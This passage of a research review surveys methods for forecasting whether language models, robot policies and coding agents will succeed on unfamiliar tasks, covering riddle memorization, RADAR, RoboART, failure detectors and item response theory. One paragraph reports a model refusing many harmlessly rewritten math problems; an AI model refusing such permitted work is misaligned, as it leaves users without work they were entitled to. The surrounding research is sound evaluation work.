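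When the replacements changed the answer to a reasoning question, all nine models did worse on the invented versions, with accuracy falling by as much as 15.7 percentage points. The models rarely gave the real-world answer by mistake, so familiar content seems to help with the reasoning itself, beyond supplying a stored answer. This modestly supports using similarity to predict transfer, since the less familiar version was harder even though it required the same steps.

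A new task's similarity to a training task can also hurt performance. In one well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The solution is that Friday is the horse's name. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the second "Friday" to "Monday", so that counting the days gives the answer. Across 30 such pairs, nine language models averaged 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered versions. People did better on the altered versions, scoring 80.5%, compared with 50.5% on the originals.

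The more thoroughly a model had memorized a riddle, the better it did on the original and the worse on the altered version. Any text-based distance would place the two versions very close together, and would therefore predict success on the altered riddles, where memorization misled the models. None of the models used extended reasoning in this test, which may have made them more likely to repeat a familiar solution. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered most of the altered riddles without looking for a trick, while every other model still looked for one in more than a third of its attempts.

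In the opposite case, a problem looks completely unfamiliar but requires the same solution. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, rewrote competition mathematics problems in 13 ways, for example by reversing the order of the words or writing the text in a zigzag, and told the models how to recover the original. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 handled most of the changes well. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the rewritten problems, so its lower scores partly reflect refusals rather than weak mathematics.

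*Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (2026) reports a similar result in logic, where models were as accurate with unfamiliar operators as with familiar ones if they could generate enough text before answering. The effect of an unfamiliar form therefore depends on the model and on how much it can write, and the distance between two texts reflects neither.

### When the training data are secret

Most measures of closeness to pretraining text require the text itself. UCE requires its word counts, and a nearest-neighbor search requires the documents. Developers of the leading commercial models publish neither, so outsiders can't compute these distances even for a task they fully understand. The software company that wants an agent to write tests can't find out how many similar projects the model was trained on, or whether its own public code was among them.

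Outsiders therefore use substitutes. One is how well a model predicts the task's text, which can be calculated from the model's word probabilities alone. In tests by Yauney and colleagues, this did not track performance across tasks. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) uses the number of public code repositories to estimate how much training data exists for a programming language. Its five obscure languages have between 340 and more than 60,000 times fewer GitHub repositories than Python. A low count is good evidence that a language is rare in the training data, but it can't show what a particular developer collected, bought or generated.

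If a model's weights are public, users can also estimate how often a term occurs in its training text from how the model internally represents facts about that term. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) describes an estimator that was fitted on a model with known training data and then applied to another model without using that model's word counts. Users who can reach a model only through a website or programming interface can't do this, because they don't see its internal representations.

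Researchers can test for memorization. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Some models reproduced as many as 43% of the riddles almost exactly, which is strong evidence that those riddles were in their training data. Failure to continue a riddle is much weaker evidence that the riddle was new to the model, because a model can learn from a document without being able to recite it.

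## Can a robot's success on a new task be forecast from its training data?

A team that trains its own robot policy usually has all the demonstrations, whereas outsiders can't see the training data of commercial language models. To record a demonstration, a person typically steers the robot through a task by remote control while software stores the camera images, the joint positions, the instruction and every movement command. Imitation learning then trains a neural network to predict the demonstrator's next movements from the camera images and the instruction. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which start from a network already trained on images and text from the internet.

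On the robot, the policy's movements determine what the cameras see next. A small error can bring the arm to a position that no demonstration contains, where the next prediction is likely to be worse. Errors can therefore build up over many steps, as in the bounds for decision processes. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation*, fine-tuned a VLA called π0.5 on demonstrations from tidy simulated scenes. The fine-tuned model succeeded in 85.8% of trials in tidy scenes but only 40.0% in randomized ones.

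### Visual and behavioral changes

A change to a robot's task is visual if only the appearance of the scene differs, and behavioral if the robot has to move differently. If the task is to pick up a lemon, placing other objects near the lemon is a visual change, while moving the lemon is a behavioral one.

*Grounding Robot Generalization in Training Data via Retrieval-Augmented VLMs* (Gao, Sadigh and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to compare a new task with a whole set of demonstrations. The task is in-distribution if at least one demonstration matches its appearance and the movements it needs. It requires visual generalization if some demonstrations have the right movements but none of those looks the same. It requires behavioral generalization if no demonstration has the right movements.

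Swapping one kind of object for another can change what a robot sees without changing how it has to move. In one test, Gao and colleagues edited an image of a knife that the robot had to put on a plate. They replaced the knife with a fork or spoon in the same position and with the same handle, so the task required the same movements. In the embeddings of a VLA called CogACT, the image with the fork was 0.021 from the original and the one with the spoon was 0.064 away, while an image with the same knife in a new position was 0.145 away.

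The distance does not always separate the two kinds of change. In a similar test, a series of edits ending with a granite counter moved the scene 0.201 from the original, although the correct movements stayed the same. Moving the knife produced a distance of only 0.130.

### Classifying a task with RADAR

RADAR, the method Gao and colleagues propose, therefore uses distance only to find relevant demonstrations. A VLA first embeds the starting images and instruction of each demonstration and of the new task. RADAR then retrieves the demonstrations with the smallest cosine distance to the new task (20 in the main experiments).

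A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, then compares the new task with each retrieved demonstration. It checks a list of possible differences, such as lighting, color, and the position and shape of objects, and labels each pair as in-distribution, visual or behavioral. RADAR gives the task the label of the most similar pair. If 19 demonstrations need different movements from the new task and one differs only in its lighting, the task requires visual generalization.

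The test data had 2,328 task variations from three families: putting an object on a plate, unzipping a lunchbag and folding a dress. The table gives the accuracy with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the vision-language model. Random guessing among the three categories would be right a third of the time.

| Task family | In-distribution | Visual | Behavioral | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-and-place | 94.9% | 82.7% | 100.0% | 92.5% |
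| Unzip lunchbag | 93.8% | 71.4% | 54.0% | 72.8% |
| Fold dress | 98.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 55.2% |

A smaller model, Gemini 3 Flash, did better on the dress, at 64.3%. Retrieval caused few of the errors, since over 96% of the retrieved sets contained a demonstration that RADAR needed. The vision-language models had more trouble with subtle differences, such as a slightly rotated lunchbag or a dress of another size.

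Most errors made tasks look more familiar than they were, which is the more dangerous kind of error for a team deciding whether to deploy a robot. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, RADAR labeled 46 visual and 18 behavioral cases as in-distribution, and 37 behavioral cases as visual. It made the opposite mistake, labeling a visual case as behavioral, only 17 times. The rule for combining labels probably contributes to the imbalance, because one mistaken match among 20 is enough to make a task look familiar.

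Gao and colleagues also applied RADAR to 35 evaluation tasks for BridgeV2, a large public collection of robot demonstrations. In 77.1% of cases, RADAR's labels matched the categories that people had assigned. RADAR found no BridgeV2 demonstration with exactly the right movements for any of the tasks, so the labels depended on a small set of additional base tasks used in training. On another dataset, RADAR detected people in the background of some scenes that humans had classed as in-distribution, and labeled those scenes as visual generalization.

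RADAR classifies the kind of generalization a task requires and does not predict whether the robot will succeed. Gao and colleagues describe its output as "independent of policy success", and like Task2Vec, it does not account for how good the policy is. Its categories are also broad, because a lemon moved by a few centimeters and a task that needs an entirely new motion both count as behavioral. To forecast success from RADAR's label, a team would need a record of how often its own policy succeeds in each category.

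### Predicting how far performance will fall

*Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboART, a method that forecasts a policy's success rate under changed conditions without running the robot in them. An image editor first alters photographs of ordinary starting scenes, for example by making the lighting blue or adding a person beside the table. A vision-language model then discards edits that don't match the requested change.

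RoboART then passes each edited image through the policy and measures the average cosine distance between its embedding and those of the most similar training images. An image counts as an anomaly if this distance is above a threshold. The forecast is

predicted success rate = 1 − (number of anomalies) / (number of edited images).

Majumdar and colleagues set the threshold using the policy's success rate in ordinary conditions. If the policy succeeds 65% of the time, they set it so that about 35% of ordinary images exceed it and count as anomalies. If 80 of 100 images edited to show blue light exceed it, the predicted success rate in blue light is 20%. Setting the threshold this way makes the forecast correct on average in ordinary conditions, but it doesn't ensure that the policy fails on the same images that exceed the threshold.

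They tested two policies trained on more than 3,000 demonstrations of grasping objects. For each of 12 changed conditions, they made 100 edited images and ran each policy at least 20 times on a physical robot. The rank correlation between predicted and actual success was 0.8 for one policy and 0.7 for the other. The average errors were 0.10 and 0.19.

Twenty trials give only a rough measure of a success rate. If the true rate were 50%, even a perfect forecast would differ from the measured rate by about 0.09 on average. The error for the first policy is therefore close to the smallest that could be measured in this experiment, and the error for the second is about twice that. Majumdar and colleagues do not report a simple baseline, such as forecasting the same success rate for all 12 conditions, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy comes from the distances.

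The clearest success was RoboART's prediction that changing the table's height would harm one policy far more than having a person stand close to the table. Raising or lowering the table by a few centimeters reduced the policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while the person made little difference. People might expect the height change to be harmless because the training data included objects in many positions on the table.

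RADAR's categories fit this example, because a new table height requires different movements and a person in the background does not. But changes in lighting and table color, which are also purely visual, moderately reduced the same policy's performance. The categories alone would not have distinguished these changes from the presence of a person, which did not reduce performance.

The forecasts can also guide data collection. Majumdar and colleagues recorded about 100 more demonstrations in each of the three conditions where the policy was forecast to do worst, and trained the policy on them. Success in those conditions rose by a factor of two to seven. It also rose by a factor of two to five under other lighting and background colors, for which they had collected no new data. They did not train a policy on the same amount of data from randomly chosen conditions for comparison, so some of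 the gain may come from having more varied data.

RoboART can only assess changes that someone thinks of and that a camera can see, so it can't assess a change in an object's weight. When RoboART edits the lighting in an image, the shadows don't change, and an added object may have different shapes in the overhead and wrist camera images. RoboART also uses only the start of each run, so it misses problems that appear later.

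### Hard scenes and good choices

A distance can predict failure by identifying scenes that are difficult for any policy. Pathak and Krishna (2026) separated this from the ability to tell which policy suits a scene in *Beyond End-Task Success*. They recorded successful runs of two simulated tasks, stacking blocks and opening a door, and tried to reuse every recording in every new scene. In some tests they replayed the recorded path after adjusting it to the new object positions, and in others they trained a separate policy on each recording. The study used 114,500 simulated runs.

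For the trained policies, visual distance between the old and new scenes predicted well whether a given policy would succeed in a given scene. AUROC was 0.85 to 0.96 when the scene's appearance changed and 0.70 to 0.91 when its layout changed. In the largest test, which replayed 50 recordings, AUROC across all pairs was 0.71 to 0.76. But when Pathak and Krishna compared only the 50 recordings within one scene, four of the five visual embeddings scored between 0.45 and 0.52, no better than chance.

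A made-up example shows how both results can hold. Policy A succeeds 90% of the time in a bright scene and 20% in a dark one, while policy B succeeds 80% and 10% of the time. A distance that is small for the bright scene and large for the dark one predicts most outcomes well, even if it is always slightly smaller for B than for A. A company could use this distance to choose a workplace for a single policy, but if it used the distance to choose between A and B, it would pick B, the worse policy, every time.

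Scene difficulty explained 71% to 81% of the variation in the trained policies' success. These figures come from two simple tasks, and the choice of policy might matter more in a library of more specialized policies.

### Error on held-out demonstrations

Another common way to forecast success from recorded data is to hold back some demonstrations and measure how well the policy predicts them. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) tested this on a low-cost arm that had to pick up a green ball placed among red ones and drop it in a basket. Cowling trained 82 versions of four kinds of policy, using between 12 and 200 demonstrations, and tested them in a total of 930 runs on the real arm. The main measure was action error, the average difference between the policy's movements and the demonstrator's on 25 held-out demonstrations.

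One of the four, Diffusion Policy, appears twice in the table because Cowling trained it on two versions of the data. The first column gives the rank correlation between action error and success, where a negative number means lower error went with more success. The second gives the correlation expected if action error reflected only the number of demonstrations, and the third compares versions trained on the same demonstrations.

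| Policy | All versions | Expected from number of demonstrations | Same demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| π0.5 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed data | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, original data | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

Action error therefore predicted success no better than the number of demonstrations did. Across different kinds of policy, lower error went with less success. Diffusion Policy trained on the original data had the lowest error but succeeded in only 3 of 110 runs. Cowling scored some policies over longer stretches of movement than others, which explains part of this reversal.

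The main reason was that the arm often never left its resting position, a failure that held-out demonstrations cannot contain because the demonstrator always moved eventually. This happened in 47% of SmolVLA's runs and 96% of those by Diffusion Policy trained on the original data. For SmolVLA, the correlation between action error and how often the arm started was only −0.18, but among the runs in which it did start, the correlation between action error and success was −0.81.

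The original recordings began with idle frames, recorded before the demonstrator moved. A policy that holds still gets these frames right, in training and in the held-out test. When Cowling removed the idle frames from the training data, Diffusion Policy's success rose from 5% (2 of 40 runs) to 49% (34 of 70). Its action error got slightly worse, but the two error figures are not directly comparable because Cowling had also trimmed the held-out demonstrations.

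Training loss calculated on held-out data can be even more misleading than action error. For SmolVLA and Diffusion Policy, this loss measures how far off the network is when it repairs a deliberately corrupted movement. It rose two- to fivefold during training, while the error of the movements the policies produced stayed level or fell by up to 29%. The best version of a policy also depends on how a team plans to use it. *Beyond Validation Loss* (Sun, Simchowitz and Song, 2026) found that success on a single attempt and success at least once in several attempts peak at different points in training.

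Cowling also measured similarity directly, as the distance from the green ball to the nearest position it had occupied in training. With 12 demonstrations, success tended to be lower at positions farther from the training data, with a rank correlation of −0.53. With 200 demonstrations, every test position was within 11 mm of a training position and the relation disappeared (correlation +0.15). There were only ten test positions, so the first correlation is suggestive at best.

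Similarity could not have predicted some of the largest differences. Four versions of SmolVLA, trained on the same 200 demonstrations with different random seeds, started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten runs. All these results come from one task on one arm in one laboratory. The lighting was also dimmer in the tests than in the recordings, which may have made the arm less likely to start.

### Choosing the right object and completing the task

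*From Intention to Execution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces 50 simulated tasks that separate a robot's choice of object from its ability to handle it. The intention counts as correct if the gripper comes close to the right object. Grasping the object and completing the task are recorded separately. The table shows results for a version of the VLA π0 whose only robot training data was BridgeV2. "Unfamiliar" means absent from that dataset.

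| Kind of task | Correct intention | Correct grasp | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 100% | 87.2% | 68.1% |
| Unfamiliar object to move | 91.3% | 77.4% | 66.3% |
| Unfamiliar place to put it | 99.2% | 71.1% | 44.2% |
| Both unfamiliar | 91.3% | 88.2% | 75.7% |
| Indirect description, with distracting objects | 55.0% | 26.9% | 14.7% |

The policy usually reached for the right object, even when the object was new, but it often failed to complete the task. A forecaster who tested only whether the policy interpreted the instruction correctly would greatly overestimate how often it succeeds.

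Unfamiliarity was also a poor guide to task success. The policy did better when both objects were unfamiliar than on the original tasks, probably because some of the new objects were easier to handle. Most of the policies grasped a Coke can, which does not appear in BridgeV2, more often than a carrot, which is common there. For some policies, giving the same object a different destination changed the grasp rate by up to 40%, although the grasp itself should have been identical.

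The policies failed most often when the wording of the instruction suggested the wrong object. When Fang, Zhang and colleagues asked for a carton of orange juice and put an orange beside it, all the policies often went for the wrong object. The carton and the orange may each be easy to recognize alone, so a measure that compares objects one at a time would miss the difficulty.

### Detecting failure while the robot works

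Some systems compare the robot's current observations during a run with recordings of successful runs, and warn a person or stop the robot when the difference becomes too large. Developers often set the threshold by conformal prediction, which uses a sample of successful runs to limit false alarms to a chosen rate, such as 5%. This limit is guaranteed only if new runs take place in the same conditions as the sample.

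*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen et al., 2025) tested such detectors on robots that folded towels and cleaned up spills. In one test, a robot trained with white and gray towels had to use a green one and usually failed. Most detectors did worse in changed conditions when their thresholds had been set in familiar ones, and they sometimes flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones. Some of the alarms on successful runs may have been reasonable, because those runs were often slow or jerky.

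Thresholds based on successful runs in the new conditions worked better, but collecting those runs requires testing the robot there first. In the best cases, balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged) was about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots.

A robot may still succeed when an image is unfamiliar, because its policy may have learned to ignore whatever is new about it. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces FIPER, a detector that raises an alarm only when the observations have been unfamiliar for several steps and the policy's next movement is also uncertain. FIPER measures this uncertainty by sampling many possible next movements from the policy. Uncertainty is low if the movements fall into a few clear groups, such as passing an obstacle on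 the left or on the right, even when the groups are far apart, and high if they form no clear groups.

On five tasks, FIPER averaged 78% by the same measure of accuracy, compared with 61% to 69% for four existing detectors. One of those detectors, which used only the distance from clusters of familiar observations, raised false alarms on 76% of successful runs. Requiring both signals reduced FIPER's false alarms. With one type of threshold, it caught 91% of failures and raised false alarms on 35% of successful runs. When either signal was enough for an alarm, it caught every failure but raised false alarms on 95% of successful runs.

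A detector can also watch the robot's behavior instead of measuring familiarity. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes two monitors that don't need examples of failure. One checks whether a policy's successive plans agree, and the other checks whether the robot is making progress on the task. These monitors help an operator intervene, but they don't forecast success before the robot starts.

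Developers can also train a policy so that they know where it is reliable. Fang, Wang and colleagues define the reliable region as the set of observations from which a policy completes its command with at least a chosen probability. They fine-tuned π0.5 on short segments in which the robot handles an object, starting from many arm positions near the object. A language model agent then moved the gripper to 8–12 cm above the grasp point and handed control to π0.5.

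This system succeeded in 95.6% of trials in tidy scenes and 98.4% in randomized ones. In an earlier system, an agent called a policy trained to do whole tasks, and the success rate fell from 96.0% in tidy scenes to 72.0% in randomized ones. The two systems used different policies, so the training method may not account for the whole difference.

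## Can an LLM agent's success on an untried task be predicted?

Most people who use language model agents can't compare a new task with the agent's training data, because the developers of the leading models keep that data secret. But they can see a large public record of which agents solved which benchmark tasks, and use it to estimate how capable an agent is and how hard a new task will be. Forecasts based on these estimates could save money, because running one agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks, costs an average of $350 to $500, according to Ge and colleagues.

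### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) comes from educational testing, where the makers of exams such as the SAT have used it to measure students' ability. Applied to agents, it gives each agent an ability θ and each task a difficulty β. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance of success depends only on the difference between the two:

P(success) = σ(θ − β) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

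An agent with an ability of 1.5 has a 1/(1 + e^−1) = 73% chance of solving a task with a difficulty of 0.5. Its chance falls to 50% at a difficulty of 1.5 and to 27% at 2.5.

Software estimates each agent's ability and each task's difficulty together from a table of successes and failures. The agents can attempt different tasks because the model accounts for how hard each agent's tasks were.

The Rasch model alone can't estimate the difficulty of a task that no agent has attempted, because it has no results to use. It also ranks tasks in the same order of difficulty for every agent, so if test-writing is harder than bug-fixing for one agent, it is harder for all of them. It therefore can't represent an agent like the one Xie and colleagues fine-tuned, which got better at fixing bugs and worse at writing tests.

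### Predicting difficulty from a task's description

Ge and colleagues predict the difficulty of an untried task from a list of numbers that describes it. They use two kinds of list. One is a text embedding, which they get by running the task and its reference solution through a 32-billion-parameter language model. The other is a set of 15 rubric scores. Claude Opus 4.6 grades each task on criteria such as how complex the fix is and how easy it is to check, and an agent based on GPT-5.4 explores and grades the repository.

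Ridge regression then learns how these numbers relate to difficulty. From tasks with known difficulties β_j and descriptions f_j, it finds the weights w and constant b that minimize

Σ_j (β_j − w·f_j − b)² + λ‖w‖².

The first term measures how far the predicted difficulties are from the known ones. The second penalizes large weights, which helps prevent overfitting when an embedding contains thousands of numbers. The predicted difficulty of a new task with description f is w·f + b.

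An agent's ability is the sum of its model's ability and its scaffold's ability. A model at 1.2 with a scaffold at 0.3 gives an agent at 1.5, as in the example above, with a 73% chance of success on the easiest of the three tasks. A worse scaffold, at −0.5, would lower that chance to 55%. We can therefore predict how a model and scaffold will perform together before anyone has tested that combination, but only if the data includes the model with other scaffolds and the scaffold with other models.

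Ge and colleagues tested the method on four coding benchmarks by hiding the results for a random fifth of the tasks at a time. The table gives AUROC. The baseline is each agent's average success rate. The last column shows an IRT model fitted to the same results it predicts, so it is a ceiling for this kind of method.

| Benchmark | Agent's average | With embedding and rubric scores | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
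| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| GSO (making programs faster) | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.932 |

Task information closed 54% of the gap between baseline and ceiling on SWE-bench Verified, but only 30% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. On SWE-bench Verified, rubric scores alone reached 0.840, about as well as rubric scores and embeddings together, and embeddings alone reached 0.824.

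Some of this information would not exist before deployment, since a company that wants a bug fixed has no reference solution to show the forecaster. With rubric scores for the problem statement alone, AUROC on SWE-bench Verified was 0.786. Adding the repository raised it to 0.797, then adding the tests raised it to 0.833 and the solution to 0.845. A forecaster with only the bug report and the code therefore gains about 0.08 over the baseline, compared with 0.13 for one who also has the tests and the solution.

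An agent's success on a task is much easier to predict when other agents have already tried it. For new combinations of familiar models and scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, predicting success from the share of other agents that solved each task gave an AUROC of 0.852. Adding the abilities of the model and scaffold raised it to 0.930.

### Forecasts for a new benchmark

Tasks from the same benchmark are similar, so predicting success on a random held-out fifth of them is an easy test. Ge and colleagues also trained their predictor on three benchmarks and applied it to the fourth. Rubric scores worked best, with an AUROC of 0.696 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.743 on GSO. The baseline, the model's average success rate on the other benchmarks, reached 0.571 and 0.637. Adding embeddings to the rubric scores made the forecasts worse. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) attempts the coarser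 task of predicting a model's score on a whole benchmark from a written description.

The task descriptions probably contribute less than the improvement over the baseline suggests. A model's raw average depends on which benchmarks its developers ran, while an IRT ability corrects for the benchmarks' difficulty, so some of the gain may come from better estimates of the agents' abilities. In the earlier test, predicting from each agent's average on the benchmark itself gave 0.656 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.718 on GSO. These are only 0.040 and 0.025 below the forecasts for a new benchmark, although the two tests used somewhat different sets of agents. A fairer baseline would keep the IRT abilities and give every task the same difficulty.

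### How differences between agents raise AUROC

In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) calculated that baseline for a much larger collection of 497 agents and 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks. The benchmarks cover coding, mathematics, web navigation, office work and other fields.

Their argument starts from the definition of AUROC. Take a success by agent a on task t and a failure by agent a′ on task t′. The forecast ranks this pair correctly if

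θ_a − β̂_t > θ_a′ − β̂_t′,

where β̂ is the predicted difficulty. If every task has the same predicted difficulty, the difficulties cancel and the condition becomes θ_a > θ_a′. The forecaster then knows nothing about the tasks but still gets many pairs right, because successes come more often from strong agents. For example, if one agent solves 80% of the tasks and another solves 20% of them, knowing only which agent made each attempt gives an AUROC of 0.80.

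The table shows the results for the real collection. The last column is the share of task pairs within a benchmark that the predicted difficulties put in the right order, counting ties as wrong.

| Difficulty assigned to each task | AUROC | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated from all the results | 0.937 | 100% |
| The average for its benchmark | 0.806 | 0% |
| The same for every task | 0.715 | 0% |
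| Shuffled at random | 0.610 | 50% |

A predictor that can't tell apart the tasks within a benchmark can thus reach 0.806, close to Ge and colleagues' best result of 0.841. Their result is still evidence that their predictor can distinguish between tasks, because their baseline scored 0.718 on the same data.

### Ranking tasks within a benchmark

Krsteski and Meyer therefore scored predictors by rank correlation with the measured difficulties, after rescaling the difficulties so that every benchmark had the same average and spread. The rescaling removes any credit for distinguishing hard benchmarks from easy ones.

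They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write out its reasoning about each task, and computed an embedding of that reasoning. They also ran a small language model on the same text and recorded its entropy at each position, −Σ p(v) log p(v), where p(v) is the probability the model gives to v as the next token (a word or part of one). Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and high when the probability is spread over many tokens. The full predictor combined the embeddings with entropy from five models, measures of how much those models disagreed, and facts about the benchmark and the structure of the task text.

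| Features | Familiar benchmarks | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the task text | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| Embeddings | 0.107 | 0.017 |
| Entropy, one model | 0.193 | 0.137 |
| Full predictor | 0.399 | 0.225 |

On familiar benchmarks, where the full predictor had seen difficulties for other tasks from the same benchmark, it accounted for about 16% of the variation in rank, based on the squared correlation. On unseen benchmarks, it accounted for about 5%. Embeddings accounted for about 1% on familiar benchmarks and almost nothing on unseen ones, where they did worse than text length.

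A more flexible regression method did not improve predictions on unseen benchmarks. In a separate comparison using all the features, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, had the highest correlation on familiar benchmarks (0.475) and the lowest on unseen ones (0.130). Ordinary linear regression did best on unseen benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.295, and put 60% of task pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Results varied greatly from one unseen benchmark to another, so a user could not rely on getting even this accuracy on a new one.

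The embeddings may have done badly partly because they came from a small model and represented Claude's reasoning instead of the task. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) used the same small embedding model on the text of 9,299 tasks from a larger collection. Embeddings of the instructions predicted relative difficulty within familiar benchmarks with a rank correlation of 0.263. Adding the correct answer and descriptions of the environment and available actions raised this to 0.298.

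The same experiment shows that a predictor can easily appear to measure a task's difficulty when it is mostly identifying the task's benchmark. When Krsteski and colleagues predicted difficulties without rescaling them, the correlation was 0.484 for the instructions and 0.508 for the fuller text. Assigning every task the average difficulty of its benchmark gave 0.465. They did not test unseen benchmarks, and they caution that embeddings mostly represent a text's meaning rather than the task's difficulty.

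Measured difficulties can be misleading. Krsteski and Meyer describe two Django bugs that OpenAI had audited in SWE-bench Verified. Their predictor rated both as about average in difficulty. Only 9% of attempts at the first bug succeeded, and the audit had found that its description left out necessary information. At the second, 72% succeeded, and the audit had found signs that models had seen the bug in training. These are only two cases, but they show that a task can be hard because its description is faulty, or easy because the agent saw it in training.

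### One agent on many tasks

Testing a single agent removes the differences between agents. Al-Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, used the results of one agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B in the OpenHands scaffold, on 45,769 bug-fixing tasks. They predicted whether at least one of the agent's runs on a task would succeed, based on features that a program can count without a language model.

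| Features | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Wording of the task | 0.599 |
| Repository, such as number of files and folders | 0.839 |
| Reference solution, such as number of separate edits | 0.846 |
| All three | 0.863 |

Difficulty is therefore highly predictable in this setting, even though differences in ability between agents can't raise the prediction score. Tasks were harder when the solution deleted more lines, made more separate edits or spread them farther apart. The wording features scored low, but they only describe grammar and ambiguity, such as the number of pronouns per sentence, so an embedding of the text's meaning might still be useful.

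The repository features scored 0.839, and a company could calculate them before deployment. However, Al-Haque and Johnson divided the data by task, and the 45,769 tasks came from only 1,553 repositories, so the predictor had usually been trained on the agent's results on other bugs in the same repository. It may have learned which repositories were difficult for this agent without learning why, in which case it would do worse on a new repository. Coming from the same repository is still a useful kind of similarity for a company that will keep using an agent on the same code.

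Together, the features accounted for 41% of the variation in the agent's success rate. Some of the remaining variation can't be predicted from the task, because the agent succeeded in some runs and failed in others on 17.7% of the tasks.

### Hard tasks and failing runs

When an agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails at the same task, a forecaster may want to know which run will fail. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues use their two Django bugs to show that AUROC can hide the difference between predicting which run will fail and predicting which task is hard. Suppose a forecaster gives every run a 90% chance of success on the bug that the agent fixed nine times out of ten, and a 10% chance on the one it fixed once.

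The 20 runs contain ten successes and ten failures, which make 100 pairs of one success and one failure. In 81 pairs, the success was on the easier bug and the failure on the harder one, so the forecast ranks them correctly. In one pair it was the reverse, so the forecast ranks them incorrectly. The remaining 18 pairs compare two runs on the same bug, which have the same forecast and count as half right. AUROC is therefore (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90. Within each bug it is 0.50, because every run has the same forecast.

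In general, the overall AUROC is a weighted average:

AUROC = w × (AUROC within tasks) + (1 − w) × (AUROC between tasks),

where w is the share of pairs that compare runs by the same model on the same task. In the example, w is 18%. In the main collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, which contained between 5,000 and about 80,000 runs each, it was less than 0.07%. Overall AUROC was therefore almost entirely a measure of differences between tasks and models. On one collection, a forecast that used only the failure rate in a task's other runs reached 0.945 overall and 0.50 within tasks.

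They also tested monitors, which are programs that watch an agent's run and try to predict failure. In the first few steps, most monitors had a within-task AUROC of about 0.50 to 0.55. Prediction improved as runs went on, reaching 0.60 after ten turns in one collection. Failure was also easier to predict for weak agents. Among 17 models, AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest and slightly below 0.50 for the two strongest.

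A forecast of task difficulty helps an operator decide which tasks to give an agent and how much computing time to allow for each. In a simulation using recorded runs of the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a method that favored tasks with a high expected success rate per token solved 162 tasks with a budget of two million tokens, compared with 53 when taking the tasks in turn. This result is optimistic for new tasks because the method used data on how often another model had solved each one and how many tokens an average run took.

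Deciding whether to stop a run requires a forecast for that particular run. In a similar simulation with another model, stopping runs based on a monitor's output solved no more tasks than working through the tasks in turn without a monitor. Adding the monitor to the method that chose tasks by expected success did not help either. Early stopping began to help only when the monitor's AUROC within tasks reached about 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget. A measure of similarity between tasks can't reach that level, because its AUROC within a task is always 0.50.

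### Agents, difficulty and similarity

The contribution of differences between agents to a high score depends on which agents are in the data. In Krsteski and Meyer's data, those differences alone gave an AUROC of 0.715. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used data on 134 tasks and 17 models, where predicting only from which model made the attempt gave 0.568. Using only the task's field and its designers' difficulty rating gave 0.826.

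Stanford AIMS Lab's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026* tests how well programs can predict AI systems' success on benchmarks that entrants have not seen. Each program estimates an AI system's chance of success on each benchmark item, first with no results from that benchmark and then with up to 31. The organizers score these estimates with the Brier score, on which a constant forecast of 50% gets 0.25.

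The entry *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (Shan, Yang and Zhao, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 was generally better at judging systems than questions. Claude estimated a system's accuracy from its name, a few public facts and some sample questions. In trial runs covering 39 combinations of a system and a hidden benchmark, this gave a Brier score of 0.199 before the program had seen any results. On four of five large public benchmarks, Claude's estimates explained 69% to 91% of the differences between systems, but its difficulty ratings explained only 7% to 42% of the differences between questions. The exception was a benchmark of factual recall.

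Claude's knowledge came mostly from the systems' names, and it was less useful for recent benchmarks. On eight benchmarks released after Claude's training data ended, it ordered pairs of systems correctly only two percentage points more often than a rule that ranked newer systems higher. Shan and colleagues also found that using a system's average accuracy on other benchmarks to estimate its accuracy on a new one was no better than guessing 50%, so a forecaster can know which system is stronger and still be far off about how often it will succeed.

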